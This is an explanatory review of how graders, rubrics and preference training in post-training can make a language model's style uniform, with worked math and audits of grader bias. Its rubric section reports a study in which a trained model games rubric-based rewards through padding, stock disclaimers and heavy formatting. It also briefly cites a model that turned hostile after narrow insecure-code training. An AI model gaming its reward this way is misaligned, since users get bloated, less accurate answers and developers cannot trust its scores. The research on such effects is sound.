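# How narrow behavioral evaluations make a language model's style uniform

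## How evaluations shape the way a model writes

A behavioral evaluation scores how a language model behaves, not only whether its answers are correct. Developers use these evaluations to check, for example, whether a model is thorough, stays neutral on politics, or will tell a user that a business plan is bad. The scores also shape the model, because developers train on them (or on rewards much like them) and use them to choose between versions. This may be one reason why a model's poems, coding answers and conversations about grief can sound alike.

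Suppose a company wants its model to answer medical questions thoroughly, so it gives high marks to replies that sort the possible causes under headings, list the warning signs and advise a visit to the doctor. After training on those marks, the model gives better medical answers. The company never scored birthday rhymes, but when someone asks the model for a four-line rhyme for a nephew's seventh birthday, it adds a heading, a bulleted list of alternative versions and a caveat that children differ in their sense of humor.

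A grader is anything that turns an output into a score. It can be a person voting between two answers, a reward model (a second network trained to predict such votes) or a language model applying a written rubric. Because of the way training works, a grader's preferences about medical answers could also affect how the model writes a rhyme.

### The stages of training

Training starts with a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next piece of text from an enormous collection of documents. It can continue a sermon, a court filing or a forum quarrel in roughly the right style, but it still has stylistic leanings. *The Deontic Gap* (2026), a study of how models use words of obligation such as "must" and "have to", notes that the training text of early models such as GPT-3 leaned toward formal, edited prose and underrepresented everyday speech and writing. So some of what readers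 recognize as a model's voice may be present before any grading. Developers then refine the base model in post-training. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting the data used in this phase, describes three main post-training techniques.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, raising the probability of each successive word in those answers. The model therefore learns layout and tone along with content. This is partly intentional, as *WildTrace* describes the aim of SFT as responses with the desired format and style. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, used about nine million samples in six categories: general chat, science and engineering, mathematics, code, and two kinds of agent work. No category was specifically for creative writing, which would presumably fall under general chat. The examples need not come from people.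 *Ministral 3* (2026) trained a family of small models at this stage to match the output probabilities of a larger model from the same company. This passes on ability efficiently and presumably passes on habits as well.

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The common form is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop, as the overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains. The model learns only from the contrast between the two answers. If the better medical answer also tends to be longer and have headings, then length and headings are part of that contrast, whatever the judge had in mind. A grader can also judge answers during training. For *Ministral 3*, the developers sampled two answers at a time from the current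 model and had a reward model rank them.

Reinforcement learning (RL) dispenses with example answers. The model writes its own, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, describe the version that uses human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains against the reward model's scores. The quantity it maximizes is

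reward = RM(x, y) − β · KL

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and RM(x, y) is the reward model's score for the two together. The KL term is a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, here the model as SFT left it, and β sets the size of the penalty. Kirk and colleagues used 0.05. Notice that RM(x, y) is one number for a whole answer. Nothing in it separates the correct advice about a fever from the headings above the advice, and both become more likely together. The penalty offers only limited protection, since it holds the model near its SFT state, including any uniformity of manner that SFT has already produced.

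Some rewards depend less on style. For example, a program can check whether a mathematical answer is right without regard to its prose. Many training recipes combine both kinds of reward. *Olmo 3* (2025) used roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with some responses scored by automatic checks and others by a language model as judge.

### Direct and indirect influence

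An evaluation influences a model directly when its score serves as the reward in RL or determines the winner of a preference pair. It influences the model indirectly when developers use it to choose which of many trained versions to keep. *Olmo 3* varied the learning rate and the amount of data during preference tuning, used a suite of evaluations to identify the best candidates, and then looked over each candidate's behavior in what it called "vibe-tests". *Rufus-Air* reports each stage of its recipe by the change in score on the benchmarks that stage targets. A table of these changes would not show whether a stage had also made the model's verse worse.

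This indirect selection probably has the weaker effect at any single step, because it can only choose among writing styles that some version of the model already has. But it affects data, settings and releases all at once, and it is much harder to trace afterwards than a reward function.

Companies apply both kinds of pressure to a model's conduct as well as its ability. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) discusses the document that sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI trains its models to follow this document and evaluates them against it. Its broader evaluations also cover sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and "personality and style". OpenAI concedes that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. The rhyme with headings would be a harmless example of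 this.

### Register, persona and context

The rhyme lacked the right register, which is linguists' term for a way of writing suited to a situation. Register shows in grammar, vocabulary, layout and tone. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (Yang and Carpuat, 2025) summarizes the standard account, which owes most to the linguist Douglas Biber. In this account, a register has a situation, a set of linguistic features that tend to occur in it, and a function that those features serve there. Recipes, for example, are full of short commands because the reader is standing at a stove. Headings help a worried parent find the warning signs but don't help a seven-year-old listening to a rhyme.

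Style, in the linguists' stricter sense, means the habits of a person or a group, such as Shakespeare's. The border between style and register is blurry. Yang and Carpuat cite the linguist Grieve's argument that authors differ from one another because they write in slightly different registers. For a language model, the useful question is whether the features of its writing change with the situation or stay the same across situations.

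A model's situation is its context: the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation), the task, and the circumstances in which the user asks. A model's persona is the character it presents, which readers infer from its behavior over many outputs. The default persona is the assistant character that appears when no system prompt specifies another. An earlier OpenAI announcement of the Model Spec described a default conversational style that was "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and could be adapted.

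A persona can stay the same while register changes completely. For example, a kind doctor can show the same kindness in a discharge letter and a birthday card, but would write the letter in a clinical format and the card informally.

### Consistent character and uniform style

Uniformity is a fault only where the situation calls for something else, and people often want a model to be consistent. A user who gets an honest answer about a contract would like the same honesty about the manuscript of a novel, and a shop that orders ten thousand product descriptions wants them all laid out alike.

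OpenAI's Model Spec makes a similar distinction. It treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can change, whereas tone and style may shift with implicit cues, such as the way the user writes. The October 2026 revision removed most of the detailed guidance on style, leaving style to adapt to what people prefer while objectivity remained a firmer default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

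The line between character and style is open to dispute, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the cuts to "style guidance" weakened the Spec's passages on curiosity and on loving humanity, and that these were never matters of style. Warmth is also hard to classify. Concern for the user belongs in every answer, but warm phrases such as "What a thoughtful question!" suit some conversations and grate in others. An evaluation of warmth may be intended to reward the concern and still reinforce the phrases, because they are easier for a grader to see.

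### What can become uniform

Complaints that models "all sound the same" conflate several problems. One is a repeated word or phrase, as happened with "goblin" in OpenAI's models. Another is a shift of register, as when a condolence note is organized like a consultant's memo, even though it overuses no single word. Ideas can also lose variety, as when ten stories use different vocabularies but are all about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter.

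These can occur separately, and some measurements show them moving in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared models that shared a base but had gone through different post-training. On 108 open-ended programming tasks, the models with preference training (DPO or RL) wrote code with less variety in wording and structure than the SFT models did, but they produced more working programs that did distinct things when run. Much of that gain came from having more working programs. Among the working ones, the preference-trained models' programs duplicated one another's behavior more often. On 100 creative writing prompts, wording became more varied after preference training, but a language model acting as judge found the stories closer together in concept and theme, a convergence that counting distinct phrases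 would have missed.

A model's register can change in one genre without changing in others. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), instruction tuning changed the register of a model's fiction, while its press and academic prose stayed fairly stable.

Measures of diversity also differ in which outputs they compare. Within-prompt diversity is how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ, and across-prompt diversity is how much answers to different prompts differ. Kirk and colleagues call these per-input and across-input diversity. To measure within-prompt diversity, they sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, scored the variety in each set and averaged the scores. To measure across-prompt diversity, they took one answer per prompt, pooled them and scored the variety in the pool.

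Suppose two models are each asked twice for a birthday rhyme and twice why a loop in a program never ends. Model A writes one rhyme about a dragon and one about a runaway cake, and gives two quite different diagnoses of the loop. It also opens all four replies with a compliment, divides them under bold headings and closes with an offer of further help. Its within-prompt diversity is high, while its across-prompt diversity in style is close to zero. Model B gives the same rhyme both times and the same diagnosis both times, so it has no within-prompt diversity. But its style varies across prompts, since it writes the rhyme with nothing added and the diagnosis as two dry sentences and a corrected line of code.

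Someone who asks each question once will never notice model B's problem but will notice model A's by the second reply, so across-prompt diversity bears more directly on a uniform style. Within-prompt diversity matters more to a person who wants twenty ideas for a story, or to a million people who all make the same request. The two kinds of diversity can also diverge in real models. *ORPO* (2024), which introduced a preference optimization method of the same name, reports that a small model tuned with it gave less varied answers to any one prompt than the version tuned with DPO, but more varied answers across prompts.

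Across-prompt diversity is still an imperfect measure. A metric that compares meanings will rate a rhyme and a bug fix as very different even if they have identical headings, because their subjects differ. If the prompts all belong to one task, such as summarizing posts from a web forum, a high score doesn't show whether the model can change register when the task changes. Averaging scores over many kinds of writing can also hide differences between registers. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that a model among the most human-like in one register was not necessarily so in another.

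### Three claims to keep apart

The suspicion that evaluations make a model's style uniform contains three claims:

1. Graders reward a manner. Between two answers of equal substance, the one with the favored length, layout or tone scores higher.
2. The manner spreads. After training, it appears in contexts where nobody rewarded it.
3. The whole range narrows. Across the situations in which people use the model, its writing varies less than it did before, or less than human writing does.

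None of these guarantees the next. A grader may favor headings, but the model may learn to use them only for medical questions. Headings may spread to recipes and travel advice while fiction, letters and jokes stay as varied as before. The range can also narrow without an evaluation, for instance if a developer takes every SFT example from a single teacher model. Comparing a model before and after its entire post-training can therefore show that the range narrowed, but not that graders caused it. Testing the graders' effect requires changing the reward, holding the rest of the training fixed, and comparing the resulting birthday rhymes.

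## Theory: why a reward in one context can change behavior in another

In theory, a company can reward thorough medical answers without changing its model's birthday rhymes. RL with a KL penalty has an exact ideal solution, in which a reward on one prompt has no effect on the model's responses to any other. If the model starts adding headings to birthday rhymes because of the reward, then real training departed from this ideal or the reward covered more than the company realized.

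### The ideal result of RL with a KL penalty

For a single prompt x, training looks for the answer probabilities that give the highest average reward after subtracting β times the KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, start from a known solution to this problem:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability of answer y under the reference model, r(x, y) is the reward, and the left-hand side is the answer's probability after ideal training. Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer to x. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

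A little algebra shows why this is the best solution. For any candidate set of probabilities π,

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best choice is π = π*.

For any two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels and leaves a simpler rule:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

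Only the gap between the rewards for different responses to the same prompt matters. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding a quantity that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves the ideal result unchanged. So if a medical grader gives every birthday rhyme 2 out of 10, the odds of one rhyme over another stay the same. If it gives plain rhymes 2 and rhymes with headings 3, the odds shift toward headings.

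Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same result as a Bayesian update. The reference model is the prior, the reward provides the evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. In the formula, evidence about the answers to one prompt doesn't affect the answers to another.

The derivation assumes that a model can set its probabilities for each prompt separately, as if it were a table with one row per prompt. A real network uses the same parameters for all prompts. Training also computes the KL penalty only on the prompts in the training mix, so if none of those prompts ask for rhymes, nothing in the objective penalizes a change in how the model writes them.

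### How a manner reaches other contexts

A style can appear in unsuitable contexts when developers apply a grader too widely. Suppose a company scores the answers to all its prompts with a thoroughness rubric that rewards headings. The highest-scoring answer to a request for a rhyme would then include headings. Strictly speaking, the habit hasn't spread from another context, because the rubric rewarded headings in the rhyme directly, but the result looks the same to a user. This could easily happen by accident when one language model judges a broad category such as general chat.

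A reward in one context can also change behavior in another through shared parameters. A training step that makes headings more likely in medical answers adjusts parameters that the network also uses to write rhymes, so the rhymes can change even though no grader scored them.

Developers can also spread a style by reusing a model's outputs as training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes such a loop. A reward meant for a playful "Nerdy" personality favored answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. These words became more common in the model's answers during RL, and some model-generated answers then went into SFT data, which strengthened the habit. If developers store an answer without the system prompt that elicited it, SFT will teach the model to use that personality's style by default.

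These routes require different checks. Developers can run the grader on pairs of rhymes to see whether it scores the ones with headings higher, and can search the SFT data for headings in odd places. If neither check finds a problem, shared parameters are the more likely explanation.

### A worked example with shared parameters

Suppose a model answers medical questions in a detailed register, with headings and lists, 20% of the time and in a plain register otherwise. The odds of a detailed answer are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If a grader gives detailed answers a reward advantage of 1 and β is 0.5, ideal training multiplies these odds by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.39. The odds rise to about 1.85, so the model now gives a detailed answer about 65% of the time.

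The same model also writes letters, which no one grades. It uses a detailed register in 20% of those too, and in the ideal solution that share stays at 20%.

Now suppose the model's log-odds of writing in detail (the logarithm of the odds) in each context depend on the sum of two adjustable numbers, one shared by all contexts and one specific to that context. Training with the reward raises the medical log-odds by 2. Both numbers contribute equally to the sum, so each training step on a medical answer moves them equally, and each ends up 1 higher. The increase in the shared number also raises the log-odds for letters by 1. Their odds therefore rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e, about 0.68, and the share of letters written in detail goes from 20% to about 40%.

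The result depends on how much of the change is shared and on how far the reward pushes:

| Share of the log-odds change in the shared number | Detailed letters, β = 0.5 | Detailed letters, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| A quarter | 29% | 75% |
| Half | 40% | 97% |
| All | 65% | over 99% |

With the weaker penalty, a model that shares only a quarter of the change writes three-quarters of its letters in the detailed register. By then, almost all of its medical answers are detailed, so further pressure has little effect on them but still makes more of the letters detailed.

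Including ungraded letters in the training mix would help, because the KL penalty would then apply to them and training could lower the letter-specific number until letters were back at 20%. If the model had only the shared number, and letters made up half the prompts, the best compromise would be 40% detail in both contexts, which is less than the company wanted in medicine and more than it wanted in letters.

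Real networks have no such pair of numbers, but one experiment found a pattern much like the one this toy model predicts. If a fixed share of every change is common to two contexts, plotting the log-odds in one against the log-odds in the other gives a straight line whose slope is that share. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models on answers from one domain that showed either unsafe advice or sycophancy, and measured how often the trait appeared in that domain and in others. For each pair of domains, the results from different models and settings fell close to one line on a probit scale, which stretches percentages in nearly the same way as log-odds.

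Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) mostly moved a model along its line, so these settings reduced the spread mainly by making the model learn less of the trait. Changing which parameters were trainable changed the slope. For unsafe advice that spread from medical to do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers of the network were trainable and 0.37 when only the last three were. A share of one half is therefore plausible, at least for that trait. However, the experiment used SFT rather than a reward, and neither trait concerns layout.

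### Why maximizing reward can remove variety

The exponential in the formula can also explain mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on one or a few of the many acceptable answers to a single prompt. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that under common settings even perfect training would produce mode collapse.

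In one of their examples, two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β at 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, the answer with the higher reward becomes exp(100) times as likely as the other, a factor above 10^43. If the answers were two condolence notes, a reader might not notice a difference that small, but the model would in effect never write the one with the lower reward.

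Equal rewards don't restore variety either. If a checker gives every correct solution a reward of 1, the odds among correct solutions stay as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β, so a correct solution that was 15 times as common as another remains 15 times as common.

When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which answer ends up more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give a case with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, in which the less rewarded answer starts out more likely (log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95). The two end up equally likely only when β is about 0.132, which is the reward gap of 0.25 divided by the log-probability gap of 1.9. Above that value the less rewarded answer stays more likely, and below it the other answer overtakes it. Keeping both therefore takes luck or careful tuning. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode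 Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure toward a single answer to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts.

All of this concerns within-prompt diversity, and a model that has lost it can still change register from one prompt to the next. Collapse makes a model uniform across prompts only when the same manner has the advantage on prompt after prompt. A faint preference is enough for that. Suppose a grader gives answers with headings an extra 0.1 wherever it is used, and β is 0.05, the value in Kirk and colleagues' experiments. The odds of headings rise by a factor of exp(2) on every prompt, exactly as much as in the medical example, where the grader's preference was ten times as strong. (These figures depend on the scale of the reward, so a β from one project means little in another.)

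The argument describes the endpoint of perfect training, and actual runs can stop well short of it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. The RL stage had no KL penalty, yet in the models trained to reason step by step it slightly increased the variety of meaning among answers to the same prompt. Most of the loss of variety had come earlier, during SFT on answers from two teacher models. When the developers applied RL directly to the base model, the model kept 93% of its variety on average.

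So other causes can reduce variety too, sometimes more than RL does. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can leave answers too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

The mode-collapse argument takes the reward as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper better known for its prompting remedy, ask why the reward would favor one good answer over another, and find part of the cause in the people who supply the ratings. Psychologists have long found that people like text more when it is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting tilt in ratings typicality bias, and model it as

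r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + noise

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and log π_ref(y|x) measures how typical the answer is, according to a base model. A positive α means that raters give typical text extra credit.

To estimate α, they used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public set of rated responses. Both answers in a pair had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, so correctness could not explain why one was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with one base model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another. The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, but some of it may be legitimate, since a clear and well-organized answer could be both more probable and more helpful than an equally correct but muddled one.

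Putting this reward into the ideal solution raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/β, before the adjustment for usefulness. If α equals β, the power is 2, so two equally useful story openings with reference probabilities of 80% and 20% end up at about 94% and 6%. The bias acts as a tie-breaker, so it matters most in creative writing, where many answers are about equally good.

Typicality bias explains clichés better than it explains headings in a rhyme. A typical rhyme for a seven-year-old has no headings, so a rater who prefers typical rhymes should give one with headings a lower score. Because typicality is measured relative to the prompt, the bias pulls each genre toward its own conventions, which could even help keep registers apart. This would change if raters had read so much chatbot prose that its layout seemed familiar in every genre, but Zhang and colleagues measured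 typicality with base models, which would not capture that familiarity. Biased ratings also can't directly explain the loss that Karouzos and colleagues found during SFT, because that stage used no ratings, though they may have shaped the teacher models.

### Training as evidence about a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a different account in *The Persona Selection Model*. They argue that a network learns to simulate a wide range of characters while it learns to predict text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, "the Assistant". Each training example then counts as evidence about who the Assistant is, making characters who would have given that answer to that prompt more probable and the others less probable.

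This account is Bayesian, like Korbak and Perez's, but its posterior is over speakers rather than over answers to one prompt. Because the same speaker answers every prompt, a reward on one prompt can change the answers to others.

Suppose the Assistant can be only one of two characters. A management consultant would put headings on a medical answer 90% of the time, and a family doctor would do so 30% of the time. The model initially assigns a 20% probability to the consultant. Each training answer with headings triples the odds of the consultant, so three such answers raise the probability to 87%. If the consultant puts headings on 40% of birthday rhymes and the doctor never does, headings on rhymes rise from 8% to about 35%. The consultant's other habits, such as jargon and closing summaries, also become more common, even if no training example contained them. Real training doesn't update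 the probabilities so neatly, but the account's distinctive prediction is that untrained habits will increase along with the trained one.

Marks and colleagues cite cases in which training on a narrow task changed a model's behavior elsewhere. Researchers trained one model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying for instance that the United States has 38 states. The same group trained another model to write insecure code, and it then expressed a wish to harm people. The second effect disappeared when the training prompts included an explicit request for insecure code, a technique called inoculation prompting. On this account, the effect disappeared because writing insecure code on request is not evidence of malice.

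Under the persona selection model, a language model can still write in different styles, because training leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant, which the context of a conversation narrows further. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related picture, in which a shared default persona underlies more local ones. Most human writers change register with the occasion, so evidence that the Assistant is a careful doctor shouldn't change how it writes poems. Headings would spread if the evidence instead pointed to a character who uses them everywhere. Such a character may be common in recent training text, since Marks and colleagues note that information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the personas of current ones.

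### What would separate the two accounts

The persona account is partly a claim about what a network's parameters share across contexts, because the network presumably stores a character in shared parameters. It differs from the simpler shared-parameter account on what determines how far a behavior spreads. In the simpler account, spread depends on how much the computations for two contexts overlap, which researchers have to measure. The persona account says it depends on what the behavior implies about the speaker, and a thoughtful reader could often guess that beforehand.

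The evidence is mixed. Mukherjee and colleagues found that unsafe advice spread less when they trained only later layers, which fits the plainer account. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. We would expect this of a character trait, but it also fits the plainer account if the share is close to one.

The rise in goblin mentions fits the plainer account fairly well. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy system prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. Adding a fixed amount to a rare word's log-odds multiplies its frequency by about the same factor in every context, so the similar proportions suggest that almost all of the change was shared across contexts. Inoculation prompting implies that a system prompt asking for playfulness should have made playful metaphors weak evidence about the model's default character. But the prompt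 didn't ask for goblins in particular, so the case isn't decisive.

A trait that belongs to the Assistant should be absent from text outside the Assistant's turns, unless it leaks into other voices. Marks and colleagues report that trained models mostly behave like base models outside a chat. But they also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model favors and one it disfavors. The model continued the message with the result that led to the favored task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, while its base model usually gave the two results about equal odds. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak in this way, but allowing for leakage makes it hard to refute the claim that a trait belongs to the Assistant by finding it in other text.

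Inoculation prompting offers a better test once researchers remove a confound. A prompt that asks for a behavior makes it more likely even before training, so the model has less to learn and there is less change to spread to other contexts. A fair comparison would train two copies of a model on identical medical answers with headings. One copy would see an instruction that the clinic prefers headings, and the other an instruction to write a complete overview in any layout. The researchers would word the instructions so that the model used headings equally often under both before training, and so that both were equally similar to a request for a letter. They would then train both copies until headings were equally common in their medical answers.

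If the headings spread further into letters when the writer had chosen them freely, that would favor the persona account, especially if other habits of a writer who likes headings spread too. If they spread equally whether or not the writer had chosen them freely, the persona account would explain nothing about the headings that shared parameters don't already explain.

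## Audits of graders: what tests of thoroughness, neutrality and criticism reward

The calculations so far assumed a grader that prefers answers with headings. Researchers can check that assumption with an audit, in which they hold the substance of an answer fixed, or adjust for it statistically, and see whether the score still changes with length, layout or tone. Most audits concern length and layout. There is less evidence on neutrality and criticism, and much of it has to come from reading the scoring rules.

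### Length in human votes

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) is a website where a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. It ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry regression, which gives each model a strength β and sets

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) converts log-odds into a probability. By 2024 some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers ranked surprisingly high. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group then running the site, introduced "style control", which adds four features of the answers to the regression:

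P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each z starts as (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count), which the regression then normalizes. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so 20 extra tokens matter little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but a lot between answers of 20 and 40. The regression estimates the γs from the same votes as the βs. The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text.

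Take two models of equal strength, and suppose that one unit of each z is one standard deviation, the usual result of normalizing. If A's answer is one unit longer, its log-odds of winning go from 0 to 0.249, and it wins 56% of the time. With one unit more of lists, headers and bold text as well, it wins 58%. Style control runs this arithmetic backwards. Say A beats B in 60% of votes, a log-odds of 0.405, with answers that are typically one unit longer. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, which corresponds to a win rate of only 54%. (The regression can separate length from strength because the gap in length varies from vote to vote.)

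With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Much of the voters' apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

The length coefficient of 0.249 reflects both a bias toward length and a preference for more complete answers, in unknown proportions. A longer answer often has more of what the user wanted, and LMSYS concedes that something like a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) had already used a similar regression to adjust the verdicts of model judges, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival human-vote leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading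 time. All of these adjustments change the ranking but not the votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on the raw votes is still using the uncorrected preference.

The effect of length has lasted. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 update by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, put the coefficient at 0.238. But the effect may vary by kind of request. In August 2025, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* recorded that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and the site returned its search leaderboard to the plain regression. A single coefficient for all chat is an average, so it wouldn't show whether voters liked long medical answers but short rhymes.

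### Layout in the scores of model judges

Votes are slow to collect, so developers often use a language model as the grader. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five model judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in markdown (the markup that produces headings, bullets and bold type). An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie. Subtracting the share of verdicts for prose from the share for markdown gives a bias score between −1 and 1:

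| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

To check whether markdown really is easier to read, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. In this small sample, they chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it much more often, 73% to 97% of the time.

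The length column comes from pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Three of the five judges preferred the padded answer. When the shorter answer was instead truncated and lacked real content, all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all five, so the figures matter less than the spread between judges. A developer can't assume that a new judge has the same biases as the last one. Pooled estimates don't show this spread. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), for example, reports a single length coefficient for model judges, 0.163, with a 95% interval from 0.058 to 0.268.

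Length counted for far more than markdown in the Arena votes, but the reverse was true for most of these judges. The comparison is rough because the scales differ, but it suggests that a developer who replaces human voters with a model judge may be trading pressure toward long answers for pressure toward formatted ones.

Reward models' scores also correlate with answer length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.369 between one open reward model's scores and answer length on RewardBench2, a standard test set. A correction meant to weaken the correlation raised it to 0.441 on these answers, which differed from the data the correction was based on.

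There is good evidence, however, that a rubric can largely remove a judge's preference for length itself, at least when the answers come from writers who haven't been trained to please the judge. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six model judges scored answers against explicit criteria. Longer answers to the same question scored higher, with typical rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, because they met more of the criteria. The answers came from two groups of writers, one averaging about 230 characters and the other about 520, and the two groups had nearly identical mean scores (0.875 and 0.868). *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) likewise found that most of its six judges scored verbose answers slightly lower when given a detailed rubric.

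### Rubrics that give points for each item

Training against a rubric can teach a model to write more, even when the grader gives no credit for length itself. A typical rubric lists things that a good answer should contain, each with a weight, and the reward is the weight of the items present divided by the total weight. Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever has ten items of equal weight. A six-sentence answer that covers six of them gets 0.6. A forty-sentence answer that covers eight, but repeats itself often and makes a few mistakes, gets 0.8.

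Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how unevenly such rubrics assign weight. In a large public collection, items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that require it to avoid something, or to prove correct when checked, carried 8.6%. The split was 76.1% to 22.5% even in HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose rubrics were written by physicians. This imbalance is probably hard to avoid, because a doctor can list the facts that belong in an answer about fever, but nobody can list every way it might ramble or mislead.

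Mahmoud and colleagues then trained a small model on medical questions with a reliable grader and had three frontier models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they saw no rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that a model can gain points for safety by adding stock disclaimers and points for style by formatting heavily. They call this a correlation because they didn't retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics.

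Graders also give credit too easily. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which the training grader had marked an item as met and all three reference judges disagreed. In 36% of them, the item had several requirements and the answer met only some. In 35%, the grader had credited the answer with something it didn't state, and in the rest it had accepted a related idea or the right general topic. In each case, an answer earned the point by touching on the subject. During medical training with a weak grader, the undeserved share of newly earned credit rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

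### Neutrality

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes how the company measures ChatGPT against the principle that it should be objective by default. The grader looks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to engage. Unlike the medical rubrics, it gives no credit for added material, so a plain two-sentence reply can get a perfect score.

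The item on one-sided coverage also applies only where "multiple perspectives are warranted", according to MediaPost's summary. If a user asks whether a bill passed the Senate, only one answer is warranted, and giving it should not lower the score. The grader therefore has to recognize which questions are settled. If it often gets this wrong, a model in training scores better by mentioning another side just in case. The item on personal opinion can also reward a surface marker, because an answer can avoid the fault by attributing a view ("supporters argue that...") without selecting its content any more fairly.

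Anthropic published its even-handedness evaluation a month later, in November 2025. Its "Paired Prompts" method gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political positions, such as an essay for a higher minimum wage and an essay against one. A grader checks whether the model put equal effort and equally good evidence into both. It scores refusals and acknowledgment of opposing views separately. To judge whether an answer acknowledges opposing views, it looks at qualifications and caveats, including sentences with "however" and "although".

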